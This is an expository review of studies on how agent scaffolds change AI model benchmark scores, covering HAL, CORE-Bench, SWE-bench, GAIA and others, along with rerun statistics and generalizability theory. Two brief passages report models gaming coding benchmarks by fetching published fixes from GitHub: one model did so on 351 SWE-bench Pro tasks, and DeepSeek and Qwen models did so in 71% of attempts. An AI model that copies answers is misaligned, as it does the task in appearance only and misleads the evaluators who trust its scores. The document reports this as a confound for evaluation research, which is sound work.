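Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues run most of the combinations of model and scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) themselves. Their 2026 paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the task with a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified Mini (a 50-issue subset), the specialised scaffold was SWE-agent, which beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons.

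Some of these gaps are very large. Zhang and colleagues' paper on harness disclosure cites HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12% with the same two scaffolds. Each gap is 17 issues, more than chance would plausibly produce, even though HAL's table lists only one run for GPT-5's 46%.

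It is less clear whether SWE-agent helped these models or the generalist scaffold held them back. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to examine the logs from three other benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, it found an obstacle such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. They did not report a similar analysis for SWE-bench, so faults in the generalist scaffold could account for some of its failures there.

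CORE-Bench Hard, another benchmark on HAL, gives an agent the code from a scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL's standard scaffold for it was CORE-Agent, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted one that uses Claude Code. HAL's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, compares four models:

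| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Opus 4.5's score later rose to 95% after the HAL team corrected grading errors and removed a task that had become impossible. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a corrected score only for the run with Claude Code, so the uncorrected 78% is the right figure to compare with 42%. The whole benchmark cost $87 to run with Claude Code, compared with at least $153 for the runs that scored 42%.

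The other three comparisons are weaker. On the leaderboard, the two Sonnet models' scores of 44% and 33% come from runs at high reasoning effort, while the Claude Code entries have no effort label, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that changed. Opus 4.1's nine-point drop is a difference of only four tasks, and each score comes from one run, so the drop could be due to chance.

The HAL team is unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Another possibility is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but got in the way of a stronger one.

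A third widely cited gap comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the standard SEAL scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. With SEAL, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the scaffold appeared to matter about twice as much as changing the model. However, comparing only the leading models is bound to show small differences. The figures come from the leaderboard of Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents.

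Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. They also found that one frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked GitHub. A gap of 9.5 points is about 70 tasks. If agents could reach the internet in the earlier tests, a scaffold with better web tools could have gained much of that by finding published fixes.

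### Small samples and small effects

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four scaffolds of its own. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models with each of them on the same 15 retail tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot (adds worked examples) | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
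| Act (actions without written thoughts) | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o shows the largest difference between scaffolds, at 26.7 points, or four tasks. Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% with the tool-calling scaffold and 86.7% on an identical rerun, so a rerun alone can produce half of the largest gap. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling on six tasks and worse on two, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.29). The best evidence for a real effect is that all three models did worst with ReAct. If the scaffolds were equally good, all three models would share a worst scaffold about one time in sixteen.

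Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences in success but very large ones in token use. They ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The token figures below are the total tokens used, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
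|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With either model, the scaffolds' success rates differ by at most eight points. But the 95% interval for the eight-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true effect could be substantial. Unequal turn limits may also have contributed to the gap. Goose had to stop after 40 turns, which caused eight of its MiniMax runs to fail. OpenCode had no such limit, and 29% of its MiniMax runs with a recorded turn count reached 40 turns or more.

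The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably too high. Goose's figures average about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which is very little for an agent that receives its instructions and history again at every call. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000. Goose's total may leave out some of the text the model rereads, although Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because both scaffolds report totals.

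In February 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested whether its standard scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and other copies choose among them.

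METR resampled its results many times and counted how often the developer's scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also read transcripts from tasks where the developers' scaffolds did much worse than its own, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

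The comparison was somewhat harder on Claude Code and Codex than it appears. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. People also normally use these products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help even though there was no user. METR concludes that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, but it could still make a moderate one.

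The largest controlled comparison here is by Dan and colleagues, who ran three open models with three scaffolds on all 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold barely changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens per solved task with every scaffold.

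In this experiment, the model explains 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, the scaffold 0.3%, and particular pairings of the two another 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues said this kind of result would count against their claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. It isn't decisive, because their claim concerns models of similar strength, and Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models. In the τ-bench experiment, the scaffold explains more of the variation than the model (2.9% versus 0.8%), but that experiment has only 15 tasks.

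### When the context window fills up

Lewis's study shows that the same scaffold change can have a large effect or almost none. In the plain configuration, the model receives the whole history at every step, and the run ends when the history no longer fits in the context window. The modified configuration starts shortening old tool results once the prompt reaches half the window. It keeps the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more as they age. It also warns the model when it repeats a failing command and prevents a few predictable problems, such as oversized set-up output.

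Lewis ran Qwen3.6 on the same 169 issues with three window sizes:

| Context window | Solved, plain | Solved, modified |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The plain configuration solved 59 fewer issues with the smallest window than with the largest, and the modification recovered about half of that loss. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit and the benefit disappeared. The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks, where the modification raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a tight window, while the totals in a wide one were 101 without it and 99 with it. Three other open models also solved more of the 169 issues in the smallest window when the modification was added. Devstral gained the most, going from 22 to 53.

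The modification helped mainly by letting the model keep working. In the smallest window, the modified runs took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the plain runs. The result is therefore a poor guide to efficiency, but it illustrates how a stopping rule can make a model look less capable than it is. Lewis developed the modification partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar work.

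Larger windows do not eliminate the problem. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, 224 of 1,602 runs reached the context limit. None of them succeeded by the benchmark's majority-success measure, compared with 47.4% of the runs that stopped normally. How quickly a model filled its window mattered more than the window's advertised size, which did not predict whether the model would run out. Muse Spark 1.2, which often filled its window, also made many unproductive tool calls. Some of the runs that reached the limit would probably have failed with a window of any size.

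### Why the results differ

The two results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code may differ partly because Claude Code replaced a different scaffold in each test. On CORE-Bench it replaced CORE-Agent, whose instructions may have hindered the model, while in METR's test it replaced a simple loop that already worked well. The tasks also differed, which may account for some of the difference. A large gap in scores between two scaffolds can mean that one of them is bad, and such a gap doesn't show how much the other would improve on a competent alternative.

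A scaffold can have flaws that are hard to notice. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes one that cut long tool results at a fixed point and destroyed a third of all results before they reached the model. One list of containers arrived in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list beside it arrived in 99.3%. But cutting results isn't always harmful. *MedicalHarness* found no clear effect from a scaffold that cut results in nearly every run. The damage presumably depends on whether the model needed the missing text.

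Some scaffolds work well with one model and fail with another. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), which uses 45 SWE-bench tasks, the Codex scaffold produced a testable patch in 106 more runs with Qwen than with Kimi, out of 180 runs with each model. Very small models are especially sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes one that filled its context by issuing 274 directory-listing commands, 273 of them identical, because a file path containing a space kept failing on the command line. The same model scored 0.786 on the same task in a scaffold with a separate tool for listing directories.

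Stronger models may not need help that weaker ones depend on. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested this with ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark whose standard scaffold retries failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the result for the model. With that scaffold, all seven models got perfect scores on one task. When the models had to do this work themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 still got perfect scores, but GPT-4o fell to 40%, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero.

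By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI, so a better scaffold could add at most three points. But newer models are not always less sensitive to the scaffold. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained more from Claude Code than the older Sonnet 4 did.

Sample size explains much of the remaining disagreement. The intervals below for the SWE-bench Pro V2 comparisons and the first four rows are rough, unpaired calculations from each comparison's two scores, and are probably somewhat too wide. The other intervals come from the papers.

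| Comparison | Tasks | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Sonnet 4.5: SWE-agent over generalist | 50 | 34 | 16 to 52 |
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5: Claude Code over CORE-Agent | 45 | 36 | 17 to 54 |
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1: Claude Code over CORE-Agent | 45 | −9 | −29 to 12 |
| τ-bench, GPT-4o: tool-calling over ReAct | 15 | 27 | −8 to 61 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro, MiniMax M2.5: OpenCode over Goose | 50 | 8 | 0 to 18 |
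| SWE-bench Pro V2, Inkling: OpenCode over Pi | 642 | 7.5 | 4 to 11 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3: Pi over mini-SWE-agent | 642 | 0.9 | −1 to 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6, smallest window: modified over plain | 169 | 17 | 11 to 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6, largest window: modified over plain | 169 | −1 | −6 to 5 |

The intervals for MiniMax and Inkling overlap almost completely, although Vats and Golev's result looks like a null finding and Inkling's looks like a real effect. The large gaps for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are unlikely to be chance, but their true size could be anywhere from about 16 to more than 50 points. Only the experiment with 642 tasks could detect or rule out effects of a few points.

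Many of these rows are also the most extreme result from a larger set, which tends to exaggerate the true effect. Developers' own scores involve another kind of selection, since a developer can tune its scaffold for its own model. Zhang and colleagues report that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 72% to 75% with its developer's scaffold. But in the results that Guo and colleagues compiled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% with its developer's scaffold, barely more than the 63.2% it scored with SWE-agent and added tools.

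### What a result should disclose

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison between models on long tasks. In a locked-harness protocol, every model runs in the same fully specified scaffold, and the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold. In a factorial protocol, every model runs in several scaffolds, and the evaluator reports how much scores vary between models and between scaffolds, how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model, and how often two models swap places in the ranking.

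Either way, they want evaluators to disclose how the scaffold builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. Lewis's list is more concrete and includes the context limit, the time limit and the rule for choosing the final result. Vats and Golev would add token use and delays. Combined with the problems described above, these proposals suggest that a published result should include:

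- the exact model version and its reasoning effort;
- the scaffold's name, version and prompts, including any changes for this model or benchmark;
- the tools, the format for calling them, and whether the agent could reach the internet;
- the context limit, the rule for shortening or deleting history, and whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning;
- the rules for retries, helper agents and stopping;
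- the limits on time, tokens, turns and memory, and how many runs reached them;
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for choosing which one counts;
- the benchmark version, the result of every run on every task, and the total tokens and cost.

With results for every run, other researchers can calculate paired intervals, as Liu and colleagues did for SWE-bench. However, the published records for 73 of the 134 submissions they examined did not clearly identify a single model.

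## Checking which tasks changed, not only the average

With GLM-5.3, the scaffolds Pi and OpenCode score almost the same on SWE-bench Pro V2 (96.6% and 96.4%) but solve somewhat different tasks. In paired results from Dan and colleagues, Pi alone solved 12 of the 642 tasks, and OpenCode alone solved 11, half of the 22 that Pi failed.

A model can solve the same number of tasks with two scaffolds without solving the same tasks. On *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long changes to large software systems, Opus 5 solved 14 tasks with Claude Code and 14 with mini-SWE-agent. The totals alone do not show whether these were the same 14 tasks.

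Such differences may not come from the scaffolds, because some results also change when an agent repeats the same tasks with the same scaffold. To tell whether two scaffolds suit different tasks, an evaluator needs to know how much the results change in a rerun.

### Paired outcomes and the rerun baseline

The comparison starts with a table that counts the tasks by their result with each scaffold. These are the counts for GLM-5.3:

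| | OpenCode solves | OpenCode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pi solves | 608 | 12 |
| Pi fails | 11 | 11 |

The two scores differ by 12 − 11 = 1 task, or 0.2 points, but the result changed on 12 + 11 = 23 tasks, or 3.6% of the total. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, call this share the flip rate. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, checks whether 12 and 11 differ by more than chance would explain. Because it tests for a difference in the averages, it can find no significant difference even when two scaffolds solve very different tasks.

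If two scaffolds both solve each of 100 tasks half the time, switching scaffolds would flip about 50 results, but so would rerunning either one. If instead the first scaffold always solves 50 of the tasks and the second always solves the other 50, both still score 50%, but a rerun flips no results and switching scaffolds flips all 100.

In general, let p_t and q_t be the chances of solving task t with the two scaffolds. If runs are independent, changing the scaffold flips the result with probability p_t(1 − q_t) + q_t(1 − p_t). A rerun flips it with probability 2p_t(1 − p_t) or 2q_t(1 − q_t), depending on the scaffold. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the first probability leaves

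(p_t − q_t)².

Averaged over all tasks, this excess is zero only if each task is equally likely to be solved with either scaffold. Modest effects are hard to detect because the excess depends on the square of the difference between the scaffolds. If they differed by 20 points on every task, the excess would be only four points.

### General-assistant questions at two levels of difficulty

Starace (2026) registered the predictions and methods for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that may require a general assistant to browse the web, read files or run code. The study ran every combination of five models and three scaffolds three times on each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

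One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, acts and reviews the answer in separate roles, and can repeat the cycle. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan once and then carries it out.

The table leaves out 314 of the 6,255 planned runs because a software defect ended them. All 314 used Claude models with one of the two planning scaffolds. The "all three" columns show the gap in points between a model's best and worst scaffolds, and the "same tools" columns show the gap between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools.

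| Model | Level 1, all three | Level 1, same tools | Level 2, all three | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The largest gap is for Opus 4.7 on Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The 84% excludes runs hit by the defect, and counting them as failures lowers it to 70% and halves the gap to 14 points. Counting them this way penalizes the scaffold for a fault in other software. But excluding them may overstate how well the planning scaffolds do, because the defect arose after the software had trimmed the agent's history, which happens in long runs and probably on harder questions. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

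Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but he rejects this because Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between scaffolds on Level 2. But ReAct had a web browser that the model operates itself, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so comparing them with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

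With the same tools, the gap for Opus on Level 2 shrinks from 28 points to about one. The three Claude models then fall in the order Starace predicted, with large gaps for Haiku and small ones for Sonnet and Opus. Gemini is an exception, a strong model that still did 11 points better on Level 2 with planner-then-executor. The evidence against the prediction is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

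The gaps between GPT-5.5's best and worst scores may be due to chance. Some gap among three scores is expected even when the scaffolds are equally good, and no two of GPT-5.5's scaffolds differ clearly.

Starace also planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control costs. A planning scaffold may do some of the work that a reasoning model would otherwise do itself, so the gaps might differ with reasoning on. In an experiment by Liu and Han, turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6's score on hard coding tasks by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but raised it by two or three points with Claude Code and OpenCode.

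Starace also predicted that planner-then-executor would have a particular advantage over ReAct on questions that come with documents. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that one no longer did once he removed the runs affected by defects. There were only 16 such questions, and two of the models already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

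### Repository repairs and contest problems

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many developers. Each model attempted 80 private tasks twice with each scaffold. Most of the tasks came from a company's code repositories, and the rest were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

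| Model and tasks | Developer's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to 7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | 2.6 to 44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to 9.0 |
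| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | |

The small average for Opus 4.8 combines two larger differences in opposite directions:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 = −1.25.

The average gap between the scaffolds therefore depends on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of repository and contest tasks, the same two differences would put Anthropic's scaffold ahead by about seven points.

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and calls it exploratory. When he shuffled the repository and contest labels at random, a contrast this large was rare (p = 0.003). But that figure does not account for the other ways he could have divided the tasks, and correcting for multiple tests raises it to 0.013 or 0.10, depending on which tests he includes. The neutral scaffold led on all three codebases in the sample, which supports the pattern. GPT-5.5 did not show the same pattern, but it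 solved every contest problem with both scaffolds, so it could not have shown a difference on those.

Arjmandi's figures also show how often results changed when a task was rerun with the same scaffold. With Opus 4.8, changing the scaffold flipped the result in 36 of about 158 pairs of runs, or 23%. Rerunning flipped 15% of tasks with Anthropic's scaffold and 13% with the neutral one, about nine points less on average. With GPT-5.5, changing the scaffold flipped 13%, and rerunning flipped 14% with one scaffold and 9% with the other, about one point less on average. This is some evidence that the two scaffolds suit different tasks when the model is Opus 4.8, although 80 tasks are too few to be confident.

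If the excess is real, the split between repository and contest tasks explains only part of it. By the formula above, average differences of 9.0 and 23.7 points would produce about two of the nine excess points. The rest would have to come from differences between tasks of the same type.

The rates also come from a sample with unusually many tasks on which the two developers' systems disagreed. Arjmandi first ran both developers' systems on 256 tasks and included all 24 on which they disagreed, which make up 30% of the final sample but only 9% of the 256. Tasks that are borderline for a model flip easily in any comparison, so both kinds of flip would probably be rarer in the full set.

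The result also depends on how runs that reach the time limit are graded. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code was there. Across the whole study, 81 runs reached the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch. With Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold reached the limit in 32 runs, 11 of which passed, and Anthropic's scaffold reached it once. Arjmandi's original design counted a timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral scaffold's score falls to 43%, and Anthropic's scaffold leads by more than five points instead of trailing by 1.25.

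The neutral scaffold's other 21 stopped runs failed, and some might have passed with more time. The contest gap amounts to only nine runs, so the time limit could explain much of it if many of those 21 runs were on contest problems.

### Changing the scaffold and running it again

Liu and Han at Shandong University designed their study around reruns. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which take people an hour or more. Four of the models also attempted 447 easier tasks. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

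On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of results, the same share as rerunning. Changing the model flipped 26%. On the easier tasks, 7% to 8% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results flipped with a different scaffold, and 6% to 8% flipped in a rerun. The agents also edited nearly the same files with a different scaffold as in a rerun, while a different model edited somewhat different ones.

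Liu and Han then checked whether each scaffold won on the same tasks in a second run. With the two Qwen models, two scaffolds got different results on the same task in both runs in 12 cases. The same scaffold won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. If the wins reflected real strengths, the same scaffold should usually have won again.

With only 12 cases, though, the test would detect a real tendency for the same scaffold to win again 70% of the time in only about one of four attempts. The researchers ran the same check on the two Qwen models, one of which is clearly stronger, and the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. That result isn't statistically significant either, so the check can miss a real difference.

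Reruns also showed that a single comparison can be misleading. HY4-Preview solved 26 of the hard tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 21 with OpenCode in the first run, but 24 with every scaffold in the second. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were almost level in the first run, but OpenCode led by a statistically significant 3.4 points in the second.

Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, a difference too large to dismiss. In 34 attempts, OpenCode ended the run when the model's reply reached the maximum length, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code asked the model to continue in such cases. However, adding the same instruction to OpenCode produced no clear improvement, so the cut-off replies may not explain the whole difference.

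Costs varied more than scores for some models. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The threefold figure in Dickson's *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (2026) comes from the first version of the study, which covered five models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a similar finding from the HarnessTax study, in which the scaffold affected cost far more than success. That study tested seven models with three scaffolds and made three attempts per task, but it sampled only 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, too few to rule out moderate effects on success.

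These results contradict Starace's and Arjmandi's less directly than they seem to. Liu and Han compared three mature coding products, mainly on repository repair. They also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and found no consistent difference between the scaffolds there. Starace compared general-assistant scaffolds, one of which had different tools, and Arjmandi's most striking difference involved contest problems, which SWE-bench Verified doesn't contain. Arjmandi's average differences are also close to zero, like most of the Shandong results.

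### Whether scaffolds matter more on harder tasks

When runs affected by defects are excluded from Starace's results, every model has a larger gap between scaffolds on Level 2 than on Level 1. Most of that increase involves ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Gemini's gap grows the most, from about 1 point to 11, but even that could be chance with these sample sizes. The gaps for Haiku, GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Opus each change by less than four points.

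The Shandong results do not show a consistent pattern either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks and by less than two on the others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed mini-SWE-agent by three points on the hardest tasks and by nine on the others.

Changing the scaffold flipped more results on hard tasks than on easier ones, mostly because the models are less consistent on hard tasks. The change flipped 7% to 8% of the easier tasks for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with a median of 13% of the hard tasks across all models. But rerunning tasks with the same scaffold also flipped more results on the hard ones. Without those reruns, hard tasks would seem more sensitive to the scaffold.

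A scaffold should have the most room to help on tasks that a model solves about half the time. If a scaffold doubles the odds of success, it raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 95% chance only to 97% and a 5% chance only to about 10%. Changing the scaffold may therefore make as little difference on a model's hardest tasks as on its easiest. On eight of the 45 hard tasks, every system in Liu and Han's first round failed, so switching between those systems' scaffolds made no difference.

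Long tasks can still expose a weakness in a scaffold that short ones do not. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten its history, and Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its context window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks but only 18 of the 447 easier ones. The model also failed most of these tasks with the other scaffolds. If it had solved every overflowed task that it solved with another scaffold, its mini-SWE-agent score would have risen by 6.7 points on the hard set and 1.3 on the easier one. This supports the claim that harder tasks make the scaffold matter more, but only for tasks that are also long enough to reach one of the scaffold's limits.

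*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer tasks, each a chain of 20 coding requests that build on one another. Between 67% and 90% of the chains had the same result with another scaffold as with mini-SWE-agent. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 completed the same share of chains with OpenHands, while GLM-5.3-Flash's share was 29 percentage points lower with Codex. A drop that large is probably a real effect of combining that model with that scaffold. The smaller changes are hard to interpret without knowing how many chains would have had a different result in a rerun.

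### Separating task-specific effects from chance

A task that seems to need a stage 4 scaffold may only have needed another attempt with a simpler one. The most convincing evidence that a scaffold suits particular tasks better would be an advantage that persists in new runs. An evaluator could run both scaffolds several times, pick out the tasks on which one did better, and then run both again on those tasks. If the first differences were due to chance, the advantage should disappear.

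The second set of runs is necessary because some tasks will appear to differ between scaffolds by chance. Suppose that two scaffolds each have a 50% chance of solving a task on any attempt. With three attempts each, one scaffold would succeed every time and the other never would on about 3% of such tasks. With five attempts each, this falls to 0.2%.

To compare scaffolds on a type of task, the evaluator should define the groups before the new runs begin. Arjmandi recommends doing this for repository and contest tasks, with more contest problems and three attempts per scaffold. His full set contains 77 contest problems, four times as many as he used in the comparison, and using all of them would narrow the interval from about ±21 points to about ±10. If Anthropic's scaffold still led on contest problems and trailed on new repository tasks, even with a longer time limit, the pattern would be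 much harder to attribute to chance.

*ShellBench* (2026) has the repeated runs this analysis requires. It covers 100 everyday tasks, 19 models and five scaffolds, with three attempts at each of three reasoning-effort settings, or 84,600 planned runs in all. An evaluator could use two attempts to identify the tasks where a scaffold helps and the third to check the result. They could also check whether the scaffold helps on the same task with many models, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

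## Testing whether a model ranking survives a change of scaffold

People usually read a leaderboard to find out which model is better. They can learn this from a ranking made with one scaffold only if the models would keep roughly the same order with another scaffold.

Suppose that model A scores 60% with one scaffold and model B scores 50%. A second scaffold that adds 10 points to both scores leaves A ahead by 10. If it instead adds 5 points to A's score and 20 to B's, B leads by 70% to 65%. More generally, treat each score as the sum of a model effect m, a scaffold effect, and an interaction effect i for the particular pair. The gap between A and B with scaffold S is then

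(m_A − m_B) + (i_AS − i_BS).

The scaffold effect cancels because both models receive it. The order changes only if the difference in interaction outweighs the difference between the models.

An interaction between model and scaffold can be large without changing which model leads. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% with EPAM's scaffold and 50.8% with Agentless, while GPT-4o scored about 26% with EPAM's scaffold and 38.8% with Agentless. Each model did better with a different scaffold, but Claude led with both. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions of this kind on the leaderboard, and six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Bulut found 15 cases where the same two models had run with the same two scaffolds. The ranking reversed in two of them, both times with small gaps between the models.

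Larger reversals do occur, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. In the τ-bench experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for first place in one scaffold and came last in another, though the experiment had only 15 tasks and GPT-4o finished one task behind the next model.

### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have a similar problem when several teachers mark the same essays. A strict teacher lowers every mark but leaves the essays in the same order, while a teacher who likes long essays changes the order. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these kinds of variation and estimates how well a result would hold up with other teachers.

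The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses the term "object of measurement" for the things that scores should tell apart, which here are the essays. A "facet" is a condition that could reasonably have been different, which here is the teacher. Relative error is variation that changes the order of the essays. Absolute error also includes shifts that affect every essay equally.

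Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent leaderboards. The models take the place of the essays, and the facets are tasks and scaffolds. If every model attempts the same n_T tasks with the same n_S scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

R = σ²_M / ( σ²_M + σ²_TM/n_T + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_res/(n_T × n_S) ).

The four variances are:

- σ²_M, the model variance: how much the models differ on average over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind sampled;
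- σ²_TM, the task–model variance: how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task;
- σ²_MS, the model–scaffold variance: how much their relative strengths change from scaffold to scaffold;
- σ²_res, the residual variance: chance in a single run, plus any effect specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues measure these variances on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their statistical model fixes the residual variance on that scale at π²/3, or about 3.29. The formula has no term for a scaffold's average effect because that effect cancels out when all models use the same scaffolds.

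R ranges from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have if testers could average over every such task and scaffold. The table below gives an invented example with a model variance of 1, a model–scaffold variance of 0.5, a task–model variance of 1 and a residual variance of 3.29.

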